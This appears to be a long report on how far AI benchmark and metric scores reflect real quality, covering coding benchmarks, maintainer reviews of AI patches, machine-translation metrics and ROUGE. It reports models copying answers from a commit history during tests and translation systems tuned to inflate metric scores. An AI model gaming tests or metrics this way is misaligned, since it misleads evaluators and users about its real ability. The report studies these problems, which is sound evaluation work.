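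If OpenAI is right that about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. That score means the model passed 587 tasks and failed 144, while OpenAI's estimate implies about 219 broken tasks. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed the other 75 or so, about a third of the broken tasks.

| Who counted the broken tasks | Broken tasks | Broken tasks passed, at least | Share of broken tasks |
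|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 56 | 28% |
| OpenAI's overall estimate | 219 | 75 | 34% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 105 | 42% |

These are minimums, reached only if the model solved every sound task. If it failed one in ten of the 512 sound tasks, it must have passed about 126 of the 219 broken ones, or more than half.

One explanation is that some tests check too little, so an incomplete patch can pass them. But the engineers gave this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. By their count, the model passed at least 105 broken tasks, so at least 36 of those had a different main fault, such as a test so strict that it rejects correct code. To pass these tasks, the model had to produce a detail that its instructions left out or contradicted. It may have guessed the detail from the style of the surrounding code, or remembered it from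 training. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged signs of memorisation on Pro in notes to their launch announcements, as Ganhotra points out, though they continued to report the scores.

Some models also found the answers during the test. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because models had copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of every change to its code. Like contamination, this raises scores, but it is strictly a fault in the test harness because the answers were in the files the models received.

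The audit may also have counted too many tasks as broken. *One to More, More to One* (2026) uses a cleaned version of Pro that leaves out only the 113 tasks (15%) for which auditors have released specific evidence of a fault. If only those tasks were broken, a model with 144 failures could have failed all of them, and its score would not be odd. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI has not published its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't check which count is more accurate.

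An 80.3% score is hard to interpret because, by OpenAI's count, it includes some incomplete solutions and some that may have depended on knowing the answer, while some of the failures were probably good code. The rise in the score is also hard to interpret. Once a model has solved most of the sound tasks, further gains have to come increasingly from the broken ones, so a model that is better at guessing what a faulty test requires will appear to be better at programming.

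### Would maintainers accept the code?

Even a perfect set of tests would leave out much of what matters to maintainers, the people who look after a project's code. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study comparing SWE-bench Verified's marking with maintainers' judgement. METR asked four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches.

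The patches covered 95 tasks and came from Epoch AI's earlier test runs of GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or asked for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. In the main analysis, METR showed them only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted the rest as rejected.

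Maintainers can disagree about what counts as good code, so METR included 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted rate is 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and about 23% would have been accepted.

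There is good evidence of a gap, but its size is uncertain. The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's published margins leave out. If the true figure were 55%, the gap would shrink to about 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would grow to about 30. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer made all the decisions.

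When maintainers turned down a patch that had passed the tests, they gave one main reason:

- **Code quality:** the code was long-winded, for example, or did not follow the project's standards.
- **Damage elsewhere:** the patch solved the issue but broke other code.
- **Core function:** the patch did not really solve the issue, or had bugs of its own.

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that did not do the basic job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

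METR also applied a softer standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The adjusted scores were still only about half as high as the test scores, which suggests that the maintainers' complaints were not mostly about finishing touches.

METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a pull request after a review. Better instructions might also fix many of the complaints about style. The conditions were somewhat artificial, since the issues were old, the maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet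 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the gap could be quite different for the leading models of late 2026.

METR's findings partly conflict with OpenAI's. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it showed maintainers 31 such patches from 27 tasks and found only one task in which the tests had rejected a good solution. OpenAI found this fault in a large share of its 138 tasks. Both results may be right for the tasks they cover, because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that were hard for a strong model, and METR checked only 27, which were not chosen at random. If METR's check missed some good patches, the gap it reported is a little too large.

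### What happens to AI-written code in real projects?

More recent evidence comes from AI-written code on GitHub. The most ambitious study, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), uses a 19-day period when Claude Fable 5 was unavailable. A US export control order cut off access on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. If those 11 points mattered for everyday work, these developers should have done worse while Fable 5 was unavailable.

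Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users and compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, to control for anything that affected everyone on the same days. With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a margin from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Hua also found a change of −0.9 points across five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next. Neither change was large enough to distinguish from zero.

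The better-scoring models may still have been more useful. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Developers who upgraded were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests merged, so even a perfect model could have added only 5.5 percentage points. Developers typically accepted their own code within half an hour, which is a much weaker test than persuading a maintainer to accept it.

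Hua's count of finished work is more informative because it has no such ceiling. In the week after an upgrade, developers who switched got 2.4% more pull requests merged than those who did not, with an uncertainty range of 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. A large immediate jump in output is therefore unlikely, but a useful gain of 5 or 10% is still possible. Developers may also have given the stronger model harder work, which would not show up in a count of pull requests.

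In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026), a maintainer of Apache DataFusion, a database project that accepts code from strangers, reports that open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account submitted 12 in under three hours. He still sees a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom instead of the cause. A benchmark task can't reveal this weakness, because someone has already decided that the issue is worth solving and what counts as solving it.

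A quarter of incoming pull requests may be AI "slop", or low-quality generated work, according to a Linux Foundation survey cited in *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026). *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that projects rarely merge pull requests that maintainers label as slop. But maintainers usually gave no reason for the label, and the reasons they did give ranged from code that would not build to a feeling that the code looked AI-generated. Both findings reflect the people who submit the code as well as the models that write it, since someone who submits many changes in a short time has probably not checked them.

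Some maintainers are more positive. The maintainer of SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, estimates that about 80% of its pull requests now involve AI (de Icaza, 2026, *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*). He writes that AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right over the past year. This is one person's impression of one project, but it is consistent with the rise in test scores.

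*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 26,283 merged pull requests to see how often projects undid them within 90 days. Projects undid 11.5% of human contributions, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from the autonomous coding agent Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. By this measure, AI code that passes review does not seem to be generally worse than human code. However, the data end in July 2025, and people chose which jobs to give each agent. An agent that gets simple, well-defined jobs will have fewer of its changes undone.

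The result can depend on how code is measured. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways to see whether AI-written lines last longer than human ones before someone changes them. Code from closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted longer in nearly all the analyses. For Devin, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed its code being changed sooner when the researchers treated every line as independent, but only 3 did when they allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together. People also leave code alone because nobody uses it or because they are afraid to change it, so lasting longer is not always a good sign.

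A merge is also weak evidence that code is good. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 73.5% of the AI-written pull requests that reorganised existing code, although many of these introduced new problems that an automatic checker could detect. Real-world data therefore have faults too, and METR's blind reviews remain the most direct evidence on whether code that passes tests is good enough.

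### The coding tests that came next

Test designers have responded to the audits by writing new tasks instead of collecting old ones. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks across 91 projects and five programming languages. Datacurve wrote each task from scratch and never published the solutions in the projects, which makes contamination less likely. According to Epoch AI, the tests are also handwritten, and they check what the program does without requiring a particular way of doing it. The agent has no internet access while it works.

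Models' scores differ more on DeepSWE than they did on Pro. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 70% in May 2026, sixteen points ahead of the next model. A score of 70% on 113 tasks has a sampling error of about 8 points either way, so a sixteen-point lead is probably real, but a five-point lead could easily be chance. Datacurve also examined a sample of Pro results and found that about a third of the pass or fail verdicts were wrong. Datacurve has an interest in that finding because it offers the competing test, but the finding broadly agrees with OpenAI's audit.

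Other new benchmarks address different weaknesses. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes two of them. SWE-rebench continually adds new tasks from GitHub so that models are less likely to have seen them, and SWE-Bench ProMax tests whether models can reorganise large amounts of code without changing what it does. Developers also report results on their own private coding tests.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) comes closer to what maintainers do. In one type of task, the model has to write tests for existing code. The tests must pass on the working program and fail after the evaluator deliberately breaks it. A model judge then checks the work against a list of points, including whether it follows the project's conventions. But only the points about how thoroughly the tests cover the code count towards the final score, so the model loses no marks for ignoring the project's conventions, a common reason for rejection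 in METR's study.

### Can a flawed test still find the better model?

Faulty tests may still rank models correctly. Hardt argues this about benchmarks in general, and there is some support for it in coding. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculated the Verified leaderboard without the most flawed tasks. Scores rose by about five points on average, but most of the top 15 systems moved by no more than two places. A buyer comparing a model near the top with one far below it would have reached the same conclusion from either leaderboard.

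The ranking was never reliable for systems with similar scores. Liu and colleagues compared the top 30 entries on Verified task by task. The top two each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only 164 tasks could separate them. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the ranking differed by more than chance could explain. On the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider spread of scores, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs did.

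A model's coding score also depends on its harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared on the leaderboard with nine harnesses and solved between 168 and 317 tasks, a difference of 30 percentage points. The scores of the top 30 entries spanned only 9 percentage points. A company could therefore buy the model used in a leading entry and get much weaker results with its own tools.

Some faults affect some models more than others. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` does not penalize a model that remembers it, and an exposed commit history helps only models that look at it. When Yu and colleagues applied their stricter tests, the leading system fell to fifth place and the third fell to eighth, although the top four had been within two points of each other. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index, GPT-5.5 running in Codex rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook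 Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, according to The Decoder.

Even a correct ranking by tests may differ from a ranking by usefulness. METR estimated the longest task each model could complete in half of its attempts, based on how long the task would take a person. It made one estimate using the benchmark's tests to judge success and another using the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
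|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first both on the tests and in the maintainers' judgement. GPT-5 is second on the tests but level with the oldest model in the maintainers' judgement, mainly because of its code quality. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because Verified has few long tasks, so the exact order of the middle models should not carry much weight. But a team that has to maintain its code for years has reason to check the quality of a model's code as well as its test score before choosing one.

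## Do automatic translation scores agree with human translators?

Evaluators can't test a translation by running it, as they can with a program, and most sentences have several good translations. They either ask people who know both languages to judge it, which is slow and expensive, or use an automatic metric, a program that scores a text, usually by comparing it with a source or reference text. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) does both with the same translations, so its results show how closely the metrics agree with people.

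### How a program scores a translation

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") mistranslated as "I don't speak Spanish!"

The oldest metrics measure overlap with a reference, a translation written by a professional. BLEU counts how many of the output's words and short word sequences also appear in the reference, and penalises output that is too short. If the reference is "We don't speak Italian", two of the wrong translation's four words match, and so does one of its three two-word sequences. A correct alternative, "We do not speak Italian", matches on three of five words but only one of four two-word sequences, so it scores lower than the wrong translation on sequences. ChrF compares sequences of letters instead, which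 gives some credit for the right word with a different ending.

Learned metrics, such as COMET and Google's MetricX, are language models trained on past human ratings to predict how people would rate a new translation. They can treat "do not" and "don't" as equivalent, but they are less reliable for languages and kinds of text that were rare in their training data.

Some learned metrics, such as CometKiwi, need only the source text and the translation. A developer can therefore use them to score translations of any new text, or to choose between several drafts before showing one to the user.

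The newest method is to prompt a language model to judge translations. With one such prompt, GEMBA, a general-purpose model looks for errors and gives a score. This requires no past ratings, but model judges have their own biases.

### How people mark errors

WMT used two methods of human marking in 2025. In one, Error Span Annotation (ESA), the annotator highlights each error in a paragraph, labels it minor or major, and then scores the paragraph from 0 to 100. On this scale, 0 means "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". Highlighting the errors first is meant to make the score more consistent.

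In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the annotator assigns each error to a category, such as mistranslation or grammar. A formula, rather than the annotator, sets the score. It generally takes off one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so a paragraph with two minor errors and one major error scores −7.

The organisers used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. Many annotators were professional translators, but for some languages they were linguists, students or paid crowd workers with a good record.

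### How WMT combines five metrics into one ranking

In 2025, 36 teams entered WMT's general translation task, and the organisers added 24 other systems, including well-known language models. That was too many for people to judge, so the organisers first ranked the systems automatically and sent about 18 per language pair to the annotators. The annotators might therefore never see a good system that the metrics underrated.

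For most languages, the automatic ranking, AutoRank, combined three learned metrics (MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi) with two model judges (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A). Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, describe the calculation:

1. For each metric, subtract the median score from every system's score.
2. Divide the result by the spread, which is the best score minus the 25th percentile (the score that a quarter of the systems fall below).
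3. Average each system's results across the metrics, with equal weights.
4. Rescale the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems.

Leaving the worst scores out of the spread prevents one terrible system from making all the others look alike. Here is an invented example with five systems and two metrics:

| System | Learned metric | Scaled | Model judge | Scaled | Average | AutoRank |
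|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.75 | 82 | 0.40 | 0.575 | 1.0 |
| B | 80 | 0.25 | 86 | 0.80 | 0.525 | 1.1 |
| C | 75 | 0.00 | 78 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 2.2 |
| D | 70 | −0.25 | 76 | −0.20 | −0.225 | 2.7 |
| E | 40 | −1.75 | 70 | −0.80 | −1.275 | 5.0 |

On the learned metric, the median is 75 and the spread is 90 − 70 = 20, so A's scaled score is (90 − 75) / 20 = 0.75. Suppose A's developer had trained it to do well on that metric, which raised its score from 85 to 90. Without those five points, the spread would be 15, the averages would be 0.53 for A and 0.57 for B, and B would lead instead of A.

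Averaging several metrics reduces this problem only if their errors differ. Kocmi and colleagues warn that the scores of learned metrics often rise and fall together, and that some teams may have optimised their systems for model judges too.

### The system that came first automatically

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fairly small system based on Tencent's Hunyuan model, came first in the automatic ranking, AutoRank, in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that it performed considerably worse than the top systems in the human evaluation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall in that evaluation, reaching the leading group in 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged.

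The detailed results are more mixed. The table gives human scores out of 100 for some of the language pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores. A place such as 2–4 means that statistical tests could not clearly separate the system from its neighbours in the ranking. The ranking also includes the professional translation where there was one.

| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best other system | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place |
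|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

Across the 15 language pairs in which the system led AutoRank, its median rank by human score was fourth, which is good for a system of its size. A buyer who trusted the automatic ranking would have lost very little for Italian or Chinese, but would have missed clearly better systems for Icelandic or Japanese.

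The Czech results show how the metrics produced the wrong winner. Both model judges gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a slightly higher score than Shy-hunyuan-MT, as the human annotators did. All three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher, by enough to give it the higher average.

The scores for Egyptian Arabic have a different explanation. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect, and Shy-hunyuan-MT's human score of 3.2 suggests that it did too. Metrics like CometKiwi usually have no information about which language the output should be in. GPT-4.1, whose prompt named the target language, correctly ranked Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT, but it gave them 84.5 and 75.0, while the human scores were 60.6 and 3.2.

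### Why a system can improve its score more than its translations

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training may explain its lead in AutoRank. The model's developers used reinforcement learning to reward translations that scored well on XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA. XCOMET-XXL is a larger version of one of AutoRank's metrics. GEMBA is the prompt that AutoRank's two judges use, though the developers ran it on a different model.

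A metric's score reflects both the quality of a translation and the metric's own error, so choosing translations by score selects for both. Suppose a system writes eight drafts of each paragraph and keeps the one with the highest score. The drafts' quality has a standard deviation of 5 points, and so does the metric's error, which is independent of quality. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points. The highest of eight random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen draft scores about 10 points above average, but its quality is only about 5 points above average because metric error accounts for the other half of the gain.

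This kind of selection is common. Eleven of the teams that entered in 2025 reported choosing the draft that agreed best with the others (minimum Bayes risk decoding), and nine reported using a metric that needs no reference translation. Training on a metric can inflate scores more than selection does, because the model may learn patterns that the metric consistently overrates.

A system called Laniqo used both kinds of selection. In English to Czech, it had the second-highest XCOMET score of the systems that people judged, but the annotators placed it 17th to 19th out of 20. The two model judges also gave it very low scores, which kept it low in the automatic ranking.

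Lavie and colleagues tested whether tuning translation systems on metrics was distorting the metrics. They recalculated each metric's agreement with the human ranking using only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22's agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Agreement for BLEU and chrF, which few developers now use as training targets, hardly changed. This is good evidence that tuning had distorted the learned metrics in particular. But even among these systems, COMET-22 did slightly worse than chrF, so tuning cannot be the only reason for its poor results.

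### How often did each metric choose the right system?

Lavie and colleagues also took every pair of systems in a language and checked whether each metric put them in the same order as the annotators. A coin toss would be right half the time. The averages below cover the 14 language pairs for which the metrics had a reference:

| Metric | How it works | Pairs in the human order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Model judge | 84.9% |
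| chrF | Letter overlap | 78.3% |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 76.7% |
| MetricX-25 | Learned | 70.5% |
| COMET-22 | Learned | 70.1% |
| Sentinel-cand | Control that sees only the translation | 57.3% |
| CometKiwi-22 | Learned, no reference | 51.5% |

CometKiwi-22 did worse than a control program that never saw the source text. The strong results of chrF and BLEU were surprising because learned metrics had beaten them in recent years. The 2025 test had harder, longer passages and more varied languages, and Lavie and colleagues did not establish which change mattered most.

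Metrics are much less reliable for single paragraphs than for whole systems. The best one for paragraphs, YiSi-1, which compares the meanings of a translation's words with those in a reference translation, agreed with the annotators on only 56% of comparisons between two translations of the same paragraph. GPT-4.1, the best metric for whole systems, agreed on 49%. These figures also count whether the metric identified ties, so chance is not exactly 50%. A metric's score is therefore much weaker evidence about whether one contract or letter is safe to send than about which of two systems translates better over hundreds of paragraphs.

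A statistically significant improvement on a metric may also be too small for human judges to notice. A gap of 0.87 BLEU points between two systems has about an 80% chance of being statistically significant on BLEU, but the gap has to be about 3 points for an 80% chance that the human scores would also differ significantly.

### How reliable are the human judges?

The human ranking is the standard for all these comparisons, but its quality varied widely by language. The organisers measured agreement by having all the annotators for a language score the same set of translations, then calculating the correlation between their scores. The correlation was lowest for English to Maasai, at 0.17, and highest for English to Egyptian Arabic, at 0.96. It was only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese. Two Czech pairs had a single annotator each, so the organisers could not measure agreement for them.

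These correlations depend partly on how much the translations differ in quality. In Egyptian Arabic, annotators could easily tell a usable translation from one in the wrong dialect, and the huge gap between good and bad scores raises the correlation. In Maasai, even the best system averaged 9.8 out of 100, so the annotators were mostly judging how bad each translation was. Most of the leading systems translated well into Chinese, so there too the differences were smaller. Even so, with a correlation of 0.23, one person's score for a Chinese paragraph is a poor predictor of another's. Averaging hundreds of scores per system removes much of this noise, but not any bias the annotators share.

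A machine translation researcher who checked the Serbian annotations found that some annotators had missed words that don't exist in Serbian, while others had marked correct passages as errors. The task asked for Cyrillic, one of Serbian's two alphabets, but annotators deducted anywhere from 10 to 90 points per paragraph for the same fault of using the Latin alphabet. When the researcher re-marked 40 documents, Gemini still scored higher than the professional translation, but Claude 4 and one online service did noticeably worse than in the official results.

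Professional translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them. The systems may have translated these passages better than the professionals, who worked for several agencies and did not revise their work as thoroughly as they would for publication. Annotators may also prefer a smooth, literal translation to a freer one. Either way, a weak reference makes the metrics that rely on it less reliable. Agreement between human judges and both BLEU and chrF was about 0.15 lower in languages with poor references than in those with good ones.

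The method of marking can also change the result. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators mark some of the 2025 English to Japanese translations again, with clearer guidelines and up to four translations on the screen at once. The professional translation had been alone in first place in the official results, but it came between third and fifth in the new ones, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro in every version of the test. The new test was smaller and left out fiction, which may explain part of the change. Even so, whether machines have overtaken translators into Japanese seems to depend on how the judges are asked to mark the translations.

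Showing three translations at once also cut the time per paragraph by 31%, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and reduced the average difference between two annotators' scores from 20 points to 17. An annotator who spots an error in one translation knows to look for it in the next.

### Did the gap persist in 2026?

WMT appears to have changed its human evaluation in a similar direction. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the general findings paper as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", and several of that paper's authors also worked on contrastive ESA.

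Automatic and human rankings still differed in 2026, and how much they differed depended heavily on the metric. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reprints results for eight language pairs from Lavie and colleagues' findings on automated evaluation that year. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human ranking of systems, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.92 as a judge, chrF 0.89, COMET-22 0.86 and XCOMET-XXL 0.82. CometKiwi-22 came last again, with 0.72. These scores are higher than in 2025, but the languages and the exact measure had changed, so they don't show that the metrics had improved. They also don't show whether one system again led the automatic ranking and then dropped in the human one.

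Some teams now optimise for model judges instead of learned metrics. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had two language models each write eight successive drafts of every passage. They then used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare the drafts in pairs and kept the draft with the most wins. They presented each pair in both orders because judges often favour a draft for its position.

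Wu and colleagues chose this method after a trial on the 2025 human scores, in which judges and metrics ranked eight systems' translations of the same passage. The best learned metric had a rank correlation with the human order of 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian, where 0 is chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash, used as a judge, reached 0.22 and 0.31. They conclude that the traditional metrics "completely fail" at this task. But the trial included systems tuned on such metrics, and the Chinese annotators barely agreed with each other, so no method could have scored very high for Chinese. The judge is clearly better than the metrics at picking a good draft. However, if drafts are selected with it, an evaluator who later scores the system with a similar judge will still overestimate the improvement.

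### When one team makes both the model and the metric

*Hy-MT3* (November 2026) introduces a family of translation models and TransRubric, the metric used for most of their scores. TransRubric gives a model judge a checklist, and the judge records the type and severity of each error before giving a score out of 100. The largest Hy-MT3 model averaged 88.50 on general translation, compared with 88.02 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, both without a separate reasoning step.

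The team reports that TransRubric agreed more closely with the 2026 WMT human scores than every other method did. Its average agreement was 0.832, compared with 0.830 for an entry that used the same judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash, without TransRubric. The choice of judge therefore seems to matter far more than the checklist. However, the team scored the translation models with different judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, so the WMT result is weak evidence of how well the scores in the paper match human judgement.

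A second test did use those two judges. Ten annotators and TransRubric each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the team checked how often each ranked two translations in the same order as a panel of experts did. TransRubric agreed with the panel 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators, who averaged 54.7%. This is useful evidence for one language pair, but Hy-MT3 covers 102 languages.

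The team also calls TransRubric "far more consistent" than people, because its scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 for the annotators. However, the TransRubric scores came from ten runs of one program, while the annotators were ten different people. The result also supports only TransRubric's reliability and doesn't show that its scores measure translation quality.

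The paper also reports scores from GEMBA, run on a third model, which offer some reassurance. Hy-MT3's largest model leads on that metric too, with 81.87 against 81.47 for its nearest rival. But the order changes among the models that reason before answering. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranks first when it is one of the two judges and fourth under GEMBA.

The paper does not report using TransRubric as a training reward, but it says the team needed a metric "to guide model development". If developers keep whichever version of a model scores best, they select for the metric's errors as well as for quality, just as a system does when it picks the best of eight drafts. People judged the model only on game translation, in a test the team built with the makers of Honor of Kings. The model scored 89.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.7, but the test did not include the newer Gemini 4 model from the automatic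 tests.

### Can a few human ratings correct a metric?

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, propose using metrics to reduce the amount of human marking instead of replacing it. People mark a small sample of passages, and the metric scores both that sample and a much larger set. The estimated difference in quality between two systems is

λ × (metric gap on the large set) + (human gap on the sample) − λ × (metric gap on the sample)

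where λ sets how much weight the metric gets. Suppose that on 100 passages people put system A 2 points ahead of system B, while the metric puts it 6 points ahead. On 2,000 other passages, the metric's gap is 5 points. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 5 + 2 − 0.5 × 6 = 1.5 points. If A had been tuned on the metric, its inflated score would appear in both metric gaps and largely cancel out.

The amount of human marking saved depends on how well the metric's score differences between two systems on each passage correlate with the human ones. When the large set is much bigger than the sample, the share saved is about the square of this correlation, so a correlation of 0.6 would save 36% and one of 0.3 only 9%. A poor metric saves little, but it does no harm if λ is well chosen.

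The method needs a sample that is typical of the whole set. WMT's human scores for 2025 would not qualify as they stand, because the organisers had people score the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most.

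## Do summarisation scores reflect what readers need?

Unlike a translation, a summary has to leave out most of its source, so evaluators must judge what the writer chose to keep as well as how well the summary is written. Two careful writers may make different choices. The oldest automatic method avoids judging these choices directly by comparing each summary with one written by a person.

### How ROUGE scores a summary

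ROUGE, for many years the standard metric for summaries, measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the summary being tested. Chin-Yew Lin of the University of Southern California introduced it in 2004 to save labour. Lin, in *ROUGE*, puts the cost of judging summaries by hand in one large evaluation at over 3,000 hours. The method resembles BLEU, the translation metric, but counts the share of the reference that appears in the output instead of the reverse:

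ROUGE-N = matching sequences of N words / all sequences of N words in the reference

Suppose the reference is "the court rejected the appeal":

| Summary | Single words recovered (ROUGE-1) | Two-word sequences recovered (ROUGE-2) |
|---|---|---|
| The court accepted the appeal | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Judges turned down the challenge | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |

Only the second summary is right, but the first scores much higher on both counts.

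Lin was aware of a similar problem. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because the only word pair each shares with the reference is "the gunman". Another version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of matching words in the same order, with gaps allowed, and gives the first sentence 0.75 and the second 0.5. ROUGE-L doesn't help with the court example, where the scores are still 4 out of 5 and 1 out of 5. Using several references helps because one of them may contain "turned down".

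Lin tested ROUGE against human scores from evaluations held from 2001 to 2003. Judges had compared each program's summary with one human summary and scored how much of the human summary's content it covered. A high correlation with these scores shows that ROUGE can approximate judgements of coverage, but not that it can detect false claims or measure usefulness.

### The summaries that readers preferred had the lowest scores

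The weakness became obvious when general-purpose language models began to write summaries. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared GPT-3, BRIO and T0 in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*. They simply asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise each article in one or three sentences. BRIO was trained on thousands of news articles paired with reference summaries, and T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarisation with the same kind of data.

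For each of two news sources, CNN and the BBC, 60 people compared the models' summaries of 100 new articles. Three people chose the best and worst summaries of each article for someone browsing the web. The researchers calculated ROUGE on a separate set of 500 older articles from each of the standard datasets.

| Model | CNN: voted best | CNN: ROUGE-L | BBC: voted best | BBC: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
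| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |

GPT-3 had the most votes and the lowest ROUGE score for both sources. The votes and scores come from different articles. However, GPT-3 trailed BRIO by more than five ROUGE points for both sources, and researchers had previously treated a gap of five as a reliable sign of what people would prefer.

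Part of the conflict comes from the BBC references. The dataset's creators used the first sentence of each article as the reference and gave models only the rest to summarise. A first sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article, so a model trained to imitate it learns to add facts that are missing from the text it is given. Imitating these sentences raised BRIO's ROUGE score, but readers voted its BBC summaries the worst for 56% of articles, often because they were misleading or wrong.

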